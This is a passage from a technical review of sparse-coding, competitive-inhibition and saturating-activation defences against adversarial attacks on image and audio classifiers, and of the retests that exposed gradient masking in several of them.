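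where ∗ is convolution. The classifier then trains and operates on the rebuilt images. A dictionary that can rebuild anything can also rebuild a perturbation, so Sun and colleagues keep it small. To avoid losing too much of the picture, they sort images into 4 clusters (10 for ImageNet) and learn a separate dictionary for each, which is what "stratified" refers to.

Against attackers who ignored the front end, the method kept between 86% and 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% on clean images. BPDA, which takes the front end into account, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 1%. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), BPDA left 42% accuracy when the method was combined with adversarial training. PGD-based adversarial training alone has reached 44% at about the same budget with another network, so the sparse front end may have added nothing. In a further test, a single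 FGSM step on the sparse maps instead of the pixels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25%.

Sun and colleagues argue that the method works because attackers will struggle to compute a gradient through the optimisation and because the smooth filters remove fine detail. The first reason is gradient masking presented as an advantage. Their parameter tests support the second, at least for uninformed attacks. Adding filters raised accuracy on clean images and lowered it on attacked ones, while a larger λ blurred the images and narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. They did not test whether an ordinary blur with the same loss of clean accuracy would work as well as the sparse code against an informed attack.

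Other evidence for sparse codes has a similar limitation. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025), which builds dictionary learning into a network's convolutional layers, reports that earlier findings of robustness were for random corruptions and universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern meant to fool a network on many images, so it is a much weaker test than an attack computed for each image.

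### Certified bounds

Some sparse front ends come with a certificate, a guarantee like the one randomized smoothing provides. The certificate is exact for a linear classifier with weights u on linear features Wx. With two classes, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is the absolute value of the score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses this result to compare two front ends. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) builds each feature from all the pixels, while sparse PCA uses only a few. The sparse version tends to have a smaller norm and hence a larger radius, and Steunou and colleagues report that its advantage persists with non-linear classifiers. The paper compares dense and sparse front ends more cleanly than the earlier papers do. But "sparse" here means that each feature covers few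 pixels, which is the property that makes wavelets better than full-width waves in the K/N argument. It does not mean that few features are active for each image.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) derive a certificate for codes that are sparse in the usual sense. They compute the code with the usual sparse-coding objective, in which λ weights the penalty on activity, and give it to a linear classifier trained together with the dictionary. They start from the residual, the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. Every active element has a match of exactly λ with the residual, and a silent element has a match of at most λ. The difference between λ and a silent element's match is that element's distance from becoming active. The encoder gap τ is a distance that all but s of the elements reach or exceed, where the tester can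 choose s.

An ℓ2 perturbation of size ν can change an element's match with the residual by at most 2ν: ν directly, and another ν because the reconstruction changes too. If τ is larger than 2ν, all those silent elements stay silent. Marzi and colleagues had to assume something similar about their kept patterns, whereas here anyone can check the condition for each image. The code then moves by at most ν/√(1 − η), where η measures how much the dictionary elements overlap. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

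ν ≤ min( τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c )

Here ρ is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. With τ = 0.12, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.19 and c = 5, the two limits are 0.06 and 0.09, so the certified radius is 0.06.

No element can be further than λ from becoming active, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained MNIST models with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, so the radius is at most 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. Their theory assumes images scaled to an ℓ2 length of at most 1, while a typical digit has a length of about 9 on the usual pixel scale. For a digit scaled to length 1, a radius of 0.15 corresponds to about 1.4 in the usual units. A larger λ allows a larger radius, but makes the codes cruder and the classifier less accurate.

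On 200 test digits, the share that was both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that of randomized smoothing. The sparse certificate is also deterministic and requires much less computation. Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps for CIFAR-10 images too, but reported certified accuracy only for MNIST.

They also prove a bound on how much higher the model's loss under attack can be on new images than on the training set. With 784 pixels, 256 dictionary elements and 60,000 training images, the bound is more than six times the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative here.

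Sulam and colleagues did not compare the sparse code with a dense one, so the certificate doesn't show that sparsity makes the classifier robust. Replacing λ‖a‖₁ with a penalty on the squared coefficients would make the code a linear function of the image. No element could then switch on or off, so the limit τ/2 would disappear and only the limit set by the classifier's margin would remain. To make up for the extra limit, a sparse code would have to produce a larger margin relative to how far a perturbation can move the code.

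## Sparse coding through competition between neurons

The certificate from Sulam and colleagues requires the code that minimises the sparse-coding objective. In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues described a circuit of simulated neurons that finds this code. In their locally competitive algorithm (LCA), units with similar features inhibit one another until only a few stay active. V1 also has inhibitory connections between its cells, so LCA is closer to the cortex than a front end that computes each match separately. Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos National Laboratory co-wrote five of the six studies below that attack LCA models, so most of the evidence comes from one group and its collaborators.

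### How one unit silences another

Each unit i has a dictionary element Φᵢ, an internal state uᵢ that imitates a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aᵢ. A simulation with step size h repeats two operations:

uᵢ ← uᵢ + h · (bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ)

The drive bᵢ = Φᵢ·x measures how well the image matches the unit's feature. The term −uᵢ is a leak, which pulls the state towards zero. The last term is the inhibition, where Gᵢⱼ = Φᵢ·Φⱼ measures how much two features overlap, so units whose features do not overlap do not inhibit each other. When the states stop changing, the outputs minimise the sparse-coding objective with penalty λ, with outputs restricted here to zero or more. The number of active units can vary between images, whereas k-winners-take-all keeps a fixed number.

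Take two units with an overlap of 0.8, drives of 1.0 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.4 and a step size of 0.5. Both states start at zero.

| Step | State of unit 1 | Output of unit 1 | State of unit 2 | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the second step, unit 2 just crosses the threshold. By then unit 1 has an output of 0.35, which inhibits unit 2 by 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 and pushes it back below the threshold in the third step. Without inhibition, unit 2 would have settled at 0.60 and stayed active.

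To switch unit 2 on, an attacker now has to raise its drive from 0.60 to more than 0.88, because unit 1 cancels 0.48 of it. This is the intuition behind LCA as a defence. But the attacker can also lower unit 1's drive, which weakens its inhibition of unit 2.

LCA can also cause gradient masking, because silent units have zero gradient and the simulation may run for hundreds of steps. An attacker can backpropagate through all the steps, or skip them by using the settled state. If S is the set of active units, their outputs are

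a_S = (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹ (Φ_Sᵀx − λ1)

where 1 is a vector of ones. This is linear in the image until a unit switches on or off, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient directly.

### Attacks that ignored the competition

In the earliest of these studies, *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) attacked other networks and passed the altered images to a model with several LCA layers. Each layer reconstructs the state of the layer below, and the upper layers send feedback down. The model learned from photographs of faces paired with images of the people's names. A linear classifier then used the 512 units of the top layer to detect whether a photograph showed the actor Halle Berry.

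The test set had 150 images of 64 × 64 pixels, half of which showed Berry. Springer and colleagues attacked DenseNet121, a standard CNN, with an iterative version of FGSM, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The same adversarial images substantially lowered the accuracy of four other CNNs but had almost no effect on the sparse model's accuracy. The paper does not state the perturbation budget.

All five CNNs started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have shared weaknesses that the sparse model lacked. The sparse model also seems to have relied on coarse features, because a low-pass filter left its accuracy unchanged but lowered that of the CNNs. The study did not include a linear classifier trained on blurred faces, which would have been a useful generic control.

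Springer and colleagues also measured how far the attack shifted the activity of each network's last hidden layer, relative to the usual spread of that activity. The shift was 0.05 for the sparse model and between 0.44 and 0.68 for three of the four CNNs. The fourth, InceptionV3, shifted by 0.08 but still lost accuracy. A small average shift therefore does not guarantee robustness, because the attack may shift the activity in a direction that changes the network's answer.

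Springer and colleagues estimated the sparse model's gradient by changing one pixel at a time, rather than by differentiating through the model. Adversarial examples built from these estimates fooled the model, although it resisted those made for other networks.

In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) used a single LCA layer to clean up images before classification. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by changing one or three pixels (an ℓ0 budget of 1 or 3). The attack searched for pixels that fooled the classifier without LCA, and LCA then rebuilt the altered image from its sparse code. They also tested a Gaussian blur and a conventional solver that handles the same sparse-coding problem without simulated neurons. The table gives each method's best accuracy gain in percentage points, with LCA running as ordinary software.

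| Classifier and attack | Accuracy without a defence | LCA (software) | Conventional solver | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, one pixel | 67.5% | +15.7 | +14.6 | +19.0 |
| ResNet, three pixels | 27.6% | +45.2 | +44.8 | +51.3 |
| LeNet, one pixel | 41.0% | +17.6 | +36.7 | +34.1 |
| DenseNet, one pixel | 74.3% | +9.4 | +8.3 | +8.5 |

Blur beat the software version of LCA in three of the four tests. One altered pixel is an outlier that almost any smoothing will reduce. The conventional solver did about as well as the software LCA or much better. Kim, Yarnall and colleagues also ran LCA on Loihi, an Intel chip whose circuits imitate neurons. On LeNet, this version gained 34.3 points, about the same as blur, but on ResNet it gained less than the software version. Simulating competing neurons therefore brought no clear benefit over solving the same problem another way.

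The software version did distort the images less than blur, and its gain on ResNet under the one-pixel attack was steadier. That gain stayed between 15.1 and 15.7 points as λ varied from 0.05 to 0.25, while the gain from blur ranged from 5.0 to 19.0 points, depending on the blur's width.

A year later, the group added a detailed model of the retina before LCA. In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020), simulated photoreceptors and horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells drive ganglion cells that fire noisy spikes. The model's LGN adds up the spikes over 128 milliseconds, and the model multiplies the image by the resulting map. LCA then encodes and reconstructs the product, and an ordinary ResNet50 classifies the reconstruction. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and a PGD attack on the ResNet50 alone, again with no stated perturbation budget.

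| Processing before the ResNet50 | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Total variation minimisation (a standard denoiser) | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina model and LCA | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina model, LCA and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The biological model was more accurate under attack than every generic filter in the study. Some gentler filters kept more clean accuracy but gave little protection. For example, JPEG compression at quality 75 scored 55.8% on clean images and 12.4% on attacked ones. LCA added about five points to accuracy under attack, while feedback from higher layers added 0.3 points, or three images. But the study did not include a generic control with random noise as strong as the retina's.

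Kim, Rego and colleagues call the output "inherently immune to adversarial examples", but their experiment can't show this because the attacker ignored everything in front of the ResNet50. An obvious next test would be BPDA with gradients averaged over the random spikes, since the processed image still works as input to an unmodified classifier. To their credit, the researchers say they did not set out to build a comprehensive defence.

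### How competition changes the directions a unit responds to

*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric reason to expect robustness even against an attacker who knows about the competition. An ordinary unit computes how well its feature matches the image and applies a fixed function to the result. Any perturbation at right angles to the feature leaves the match unchanged, so the output stays the same. The images that produce a given output therefore form a flat surface.

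In LCA, such a perturbation can excite a competitor. Suppose, in the two-unit example, that unit 1's drive stays at 1.0 while unit 2's drive rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Once unit 2's drive passes 0.88, unit 2 becomes active and inhibits unit 1. At 1.0, both units have an output of 0.33, so unit 1's output has fallen from 0.60 although its own feature is as strong as before. To keep unit 1's output constant, its drive would have to rise as well, so the surface of equal output bends outwards, away from the origin.

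A gradient attack on a unit moves at right angles to the surfaces on which the unit's response is constant. If these surfaces are flat, the attack moves parallel to the unit's feature wherever it starts, but if they bend outwards around the feature, it moves towards the feature and then along it. Paiton and colleagues therefore predict that curved surfaces will make perturbations look more like real image features, such as the strokes of another digit.

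They measured the curvature in 100 units, using 600 two-dimensional slices of image space per unit. The surfaces bent outwards in nearly all the slices that were relevant to natural images, and bent more strongly when the dictionary had more elements. LCA units were also more selective, responding strongly to fewer natural image patches than linear units with identical features.

The geometry predicts the direction of an attack but not its size, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge. Competition can even make a unit more sensitive. When both units in the example are active, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ν can change the output of unit 1 by up to

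ν / √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67ν

compared with ν for a unit without competitors. With an overlap of 0.95 the factor is 3.2. Two active units with similar features split the image between them, and a small change can shift the split considerably. Competition therefore protects a unit whose rivals are well below threshold, but can expose one with a close rival.

Paiton and colleagues attacked fully connected networks on MNIST and on cropped greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Some networks had an LCA first layer and others had an ordinary one. The two kinds had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and matched confidence. The attack used gradients through the whole network, including the LCA layer, to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. It had no limit on the size of the change and stopped when the network was 90% confident in that class, so the result is the distance the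 image moved rather than robust accuracy.

Fooling the LCA networks required a larger perturbation on average in all but one comparison. On MNIST, the altered digits tended to resemble the target class, as predicted. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. It was unclear whether the CIFAR-10 perturbations resembled anything in the target class.

However, the LCA layer differed from the ordinary layer in two ways. Its neurons competed, and it learned its features without class labels, while the ordinary layer learned from labels. Bakiskan and colleagues' results suggest that learning features without labels may affect robustness by itself. Testing a layer with the same unlabelled features but a simple threshold instead of competition would separate the two effects. Lundquist (2020), one of Paiton's co-authors, reports in a dissertation that the encoding step, rather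 than the learned dictionary, helps classification. That finding concerns classification performance, so it doesn't show which of the two makes the network harder to attack.

### White-box attacks on LCANets

*LCANets* (Teti, Kenyon and colleagues, 2022) uses LCA as the first layer of a CNN. The later layers work directly on the sparse code, so the model never reconstructs the image. The researchers tested it on image recognition (CIFAR-10) and on action recognition in video clips (UCF-101 and HMDB-51). Its accuracy was competitive with that of standard CNNs on clean data and significantly higher on corrupted images.

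The researchers ran the attacks on UCF-101. In a black-box attack, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, the LCA network was competitive with a VOneNet and an adversarially trained network, according to Teti's conference slides. The researchers then ran PGD as a white-box attack, with full knowledge of the LCA layer. They describe this as the first such attack on a sparse-coding layer in a CNN (Paiton and colleagues had attacked fully connected networks). They concluded that a sparse-coding layer gives little protection against a white-box attack, although earlier researchers had expected it to help.

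This is the most important result in this line of work because it comes from researchers who had reason to hope for the opposite. It also suggests that the earlier resistance to transferred attacks came from differences between the models' features. A perturbation designed for one network may not affect another with different features, even if the second is just as easy to fool when attacked directly.

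Teti and colleagues also report that adding an LCA front end to adversarially trained CNNs significantly improved their robustness to corruptions and attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared against adversarial training alone, which is the right control. But such combinations have often failed under adaptive attacks, so this one is worth retesting independently.

In *LCANets++*, a follow-up on audio, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. They trained small networks to distinguish the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop", and compared a CNN with two ordinary convolutional layers to versions with one or two LCA layers instead. The attacks changed the frequency features computed from the sound, within an ℓ∞ budget that is not comparable with the budgets for images.

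| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 86.6% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | 93.9% | 26.1% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Two LCA layers | 95.0% | 67.9% | 58.8% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

The network with one LCA layer was far less robust than the ordinary CNN, with 2.8% accuracy against 38.2% under PGD at 0.01. One reason could be that units with close competitors are more sensitive, though the study did not examine this.

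The network with two LCA layers looks much better, but its results show signs of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.03, single-step FGSM lowered accuracy by 15 points more than PGD did. Tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered accuracy under PGD by only two points. Robust accuracy at 0.03 is at most the 41.4% measured under FGSM, and guessing among three words would give about 33%. A second LCA layer adds another long simulation and set of thresholds, so an attack that works on one layer may get stuck on two. Dibbo and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get around gradient masking.

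In their black-box test, the network with one LCA layer kept 88.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.05, and the one with two kept 90.5%. But the ordinary CNN also kept 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy. All three figures are within half a point of those under random Gaussian noise at the same setting. The black-box attack was apparently no stronger than noise, so high accuracy against it is little evidence of robustness.

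### Sparsity and inhibition in newer models

Several newer models use sparsity or inhibition in simpler ways. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, subtract blurred copies of an image from the original, as a centre-surround filter would. They then set the weakest responses to zero by applying a threshold to each one, rather than having the responses inhibit each other.

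The "robustness" in this title means robustness to darkness and bad weather. The researchers trained networks to label every pixel in daytime street scenes, then tested them on scenes at night and in bad weather. The contrast filter improved the results at night without lowering them by day. This improvement appeared before any responses were set to zero, so it came from the filter itself. Accuracy stayed about the same with up to 70% of the values removed, so sparsity mainly made the images easier to compress.

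*ConwayNet* (2026) adds lateral inhibition inspired by the Game of Life, a grid simulation in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. It reports results for noise and patches pasted onto the image, neither of which tests resistance to gradient attacks. In a small CNN, inhibition raised accuracy under noise by more than ten percentage points on every dataset. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels changed 17.0% of correct predictions with inhibition and 21.3% without it. In a small fully connected network, the benefit depended on how long the comparison network had trained.

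Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, use competition during learning. The weight from input i to hidden unit j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η zⱼ (xᵢ − Σₖ zₖ wᵢₖ)

where zⱼ is the unit's activity and η is the learning rate. The bracket contains the part of the input that the units together have not yet explained, so each unit learns from what is left over. This produces sparse weights without a separate penalty. After training, each hidden unit simply computes a weighted sum, so an attacker does not have to deal with recurrent inhibition.

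Inoue and colleagues tested fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that their networks resisted adversarial attacks better than networks trained with standard backpropagation or an earlier brain-inspired learning rule, but were slightly less accurate on clean images. Neither comparison method is a defence, so the result doesn't show how their networks would compare with adversarially trained ones.

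### The cost of running and attacking LCA

LCA is slow on ordinary computers. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) trains a CNN to predict the final states and starts the simulation from that prediction. This reduced the number of iterations from 800 to 200 when the researchers removed Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10 images. They did not test adversarial attacks, and the predictor may create a new weakness. Their main version uses a hard threshold, which can make the final code depend on the starting point, so an attacker might steer the code by fooling the predictor.

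LCA can also run on special hardware. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) run it on the Loihi 2 chip with 1,000 iterations per image. The chip stores the states with limited precision, which would make gradients harder to obtain from the hardware, but an attacker could compute them on a software copy instead.

The amount of computation also affects how thoroughly researchers can test the defence. If each simulation takes 1,000 iterations, a 100-step PGD attack takes 100,000 iterations per image, not counting random restarts. An attacker can reduce this number by starting each simulation from the final states of the previous attack step, since the image has hardly changed. With the soft threshold in the equations above, the minimisation problem is convex, so this shortcut doesn't weaken the attack as long as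 the simulation still settles.

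## Saturating and sparse activation functions inside the network

LCA needs hundreds of iterations to silence most of its units. Changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input h into its output, takes less computation. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, h). Older ones often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. On these flat parts, a small perturbation barely changes the unit's output, which looks like robustness, but the gradient is also zero or close to it, which can cause gradient masking.

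### A penalty that pushes units into their flat range

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the idea that networks are vulnerable because their units add up many inputs, so many tiny changes can accumulate. Real neurons may partly avoid this because their inputs arrive on dendrites, branched fibres with channels that open above a threshold. Nayebi and Ganguli put the number of synapses that can sum linearly at roughly 10 to 100. Much of the dendritic tree is then far below or far above threshold, where a small change has little effect.

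Their networks contain no model of a dendrite. They imitate only the switch-like behaviour, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ φ(h), summed over all units in all layers

For ReLU, φ(h) is the distance from h to the flat range, which is max(0, h). For the sigmoid, φ(h) is the slope of the curve, which is 0.25 at h = 0 and about 0.00005 at h = 10. λ starts at zero and increases gradually during training.

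With ReLU, max(0, h) is also the unit's output, so the penalty is λ times the total activity. This is sparse coding's ℓ1 penalty without the reconstruction error term, so a "saturating" ReLU network is a sparse one.

Nayebi and Ganguli trained two fully connected networks and a CNN on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

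| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.4% | 99.4%, 5.6% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.3%, 81.7% | 92.3%, 91.0% | 99.3%, 83.8% |
| Saturating penalty | 97.0%, 94.4% | 95.2%, 94.6% | 99.3%, 98.5% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks in every column, without training on adversarial examples themselves. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that the saturated networks resisted iterative attacks, including ones that use second derivatives.

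They looked for the cause inside the networks. Images of different digits produced more widely separated patterns of activity than in ordinary networks, and the weights had a heavy-tailed distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones, like synapses in the brain. Heavy tails can help even a linear classifier. An FGSM attack shifts its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A classifier with a hundred weights of 0.1 and one with a single weight of 1 have the same ℓ2 length, but their absolute weights sum to 10 and 1, so the attack shifts the second classifier's score a tenth as much. The two would be equally vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack.

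### Gradients that round to zero

Within weeks, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* offered a simpler explanation. Brendel and Bethge (2017) rebuilt the two fully connected networks and examined the gradients that FGSM used. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

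The zeros come from rounding. The slope of a sigmoid is never exactly zero, but at h = 20 its output is 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as 1. It then calculates the slope as 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

Brendel and Bethge got around this by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain g, so that each unit outputs sigmoid(g·h). If h is 5,000, a gain of 1 gives an output of 1 and a computed slope of zero. A gain of 0.001 gives nearly the same output, 0.993, but a slope of about 0.000007. The computer can easily represent a slope that small, and FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. They then fed the resulting adversarial image to the original network.

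With these gradients, FGSM reduced the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the final step that turns scores into probabilities had saturated. Scaling the scores down before that step let FGSM reduce the network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

In their comment, Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and the originals. They also did not test the CNN or the iterative attacks from the original paper. But an iterative attack that relies on the same gradients has the same problem at its first step, and so does any derivative-based measure of the network's flatness. The widely separated activity patterns and heavy-tailed weights may be real properties of saturated networks, but the rebuilt versions had almost no robustness to a single accurately computed attack step.

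### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to disrupt gradients on purpose. They accepted that adversarial examples may always exist and asked for a network in which these are "evasive rather than eliminated". Their activation function, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero:

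output of unit j = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise

Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio γ instead of k. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 10,000 units keeps 1,000. In a CNN, all channels and positions in a layer compete together.

The idea behind k-WTA goes back to models of neural circuits from the 1980s, in which units that excite themselves and inhibit their neighbours pick out the largest input. k-WTA ranks the values to find the winners instead of simulating inhibition. An LCA unit's output shrinks to zero before the unit drops out, whereas a k-WTA unit's output jumps between zero and its full value when the unit enters or leaves the top k.

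This makes the network's output jump. Suppose four units have values 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and k is 2. A unit in the next layer weights them by 1, 2, −2 and 0, so its input is 0.90 + 2 × 0.51 = 1.92. If an attacker lowers the second value by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01, the third unit replaces the second among the winners, and the input becomes 0.90 − 2 × 0.51 = −0.12. The input drops by 2.04, but the gradient at the original image implies a drop of only 0.02, because the silent third unit has no gradient. With ReLU, the same perturbation would lower the input from 0.92 to 0.88.

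A smaller γ makes the jumps larger, because the units that enter and leave the set of winners then have higher values. A jump in one layer can also change which units win in the next.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, almost any perturbation above a given size changes the set of winners, unless it only rescales the image. For a perturbation of 8/255 on a typical CIFAR-10 image with γ = 0.1, the formula for the required width gives about 120 million units if its unspecified constant is 1, but trained networks were jagged at far smaller widths. The theorem concerns where the gradient breaks down, so it doesn't limit how many adversarial examples exist.

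Xiao and colleagues argue that these jumps do not prevent training, which also relies on gradients, because they are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes. They attribute this to the network having far more weights than the image has pixels. For γ below 0.2, they first train with a larger ratio and then reduce it in small steps.

### The claimed accuracy and the retest

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in the tests behind these figures. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts. Two of them minimise ℓ2 distance and should have been much less effective at an ℓ∞ budget than attacks designed for it, but accuracy under the two kinds of attack often differed by only a few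 points. This suggests the ℓ∞ attacks were underperforming.

The only black-box test used adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes this as a weak transfer attack and notes that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the model. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claimed accuracy of 50% or less.

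Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from a clean image. Even when the image changed by no more than 0.1%, the scores repeatedly jumped to new levels and stayed roughly constant between jumps, so the gradient at any point describes only the flat stretch around it.

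They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each attack step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The second figure is more damaging, because adversarial training with PGD works well in networks without k-WTA. Adding k-WTA seems to have undone that benefit by weakening the attack used in training.

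RobustBench lists a different k-WTA network, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. Its accuracy was 18.5% under standard AutoAttack but fell to 7.4% when the testers ran one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and Square Attack with 30 restarts. The standard AutoAttack result therefore overestimated the network's robustness by at least 11 percentage points.

### Why averaging recovers a useful direction

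Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an example that makes the general problem easy to see. Put a staircase in front of an undefended network:

s(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, this only rounds the pixels to the precision of an ordinary image file. The network is as easy to fool as before, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero. CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from gradients at random points near an image, would rate this network as highly robust.

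The step function keeps the overall slope. With c = 10, it rises from 0.3 at x = 0.22 to 0.8 at x = 0.72, an average slope of 1, the same as without the steps. An attacker only has to compare points further apart than the width of a step to find it.

For a whole image, the attacker can do this with random noise δ of standard deviation σ. The slope of the smoothed loss is

∇ₓ E[L(x + δ)] = E[ δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) ] / 2σ²

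Each pair of points shows whether moving along δ raises the loss. Averaging over many pairs largely cancels the small jumps and leaves the trend across the region. This trend matters to an attacker with a budget of 8/255, which is large enough to cross many plateaus. A network that classifies unseen images must have such a trend, because otherwise its output could not depend on the image in an orderly way.

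This formula uses differences in the loss because averaging gradients at the sampled points would still give zero for a staircase, where every one of those gradients is zero. The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print averages gradients, but they describe a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates slopes from differences.

Xiao and colleagues had expected any attack based on estimated gradients to fail, because an attacker would need a smooth substitute for k-WTA in every layer and the errors would build up from layer to layer. Estimating the gradient from the whole network's output avoids this problem because it needs no substitutes. However, it takes a lot of computation, since 100 steps with 20,000 samples each require two million evaluations per image.

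Jaggedness can even make a network easier to fool. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps could cause errors on inputs that a smooth network would have classified correctly and confidently.

### The sparse Fourier defence

The same retest covered a sparse defence that processes the image before it reaches the network. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) proposed it in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* against ℓ0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Their algorithm approximates the image by its largest cosine coefficients, which are the strengths of wave patterns that span the whole image. It repeats the estimate several times to reduce the influence of corrupted pixels. A classifier trained on such reconstructions then labels the result.

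Spreading each pattern over the whole image limits the effect of a single pixel. On a 28 × 28 digit, turning one black pixel white changes any coefficient by at most about 0.07. The effects of changing fifteen random pixels would partly cancel, but an attacker who places the changes at the peaks of one pattern can shift its coefficient by about 1.

Bafna and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and against adversarial patches on ImageNet. On MNIST, they reported over 75% accuracy when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues considered this implausible, since other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to change how people read a digit. The original attacks targeted only the classifier, and the defence then cleaned up the result. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the whole system, a standard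 ℓ0 attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. Every step of the defence was already differentiable, so the attack did not need a substitute gradient.

### MeanSparse

Saturation and k-WTA were supposed to make networks robust by themselves or to help them learn robustness. MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a network that adversarial training has already made robust. It adds an operator next to the activation functions and leaves the trained weights alone. For a feature value a, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, the operator is

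output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

The constant α sets the width of the band around the mean. If μ is 0.40 and the band extends 0.10 to either side, values of 0.35 and 0.46 both become 0.40, while 0.52 stays as it is. The deviations from the mean are sparse, because most of them become zero, but the features themselves can all remain active.

Amini and colleagues motivate the method statistically, arguing that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct classification but that attackers can exploit them. The method does not imitate the brain and adds no noise, blur or new filters, so comparing the same trained network with and without the operator is an unusually clean test of whether this kind of sparsity helps.

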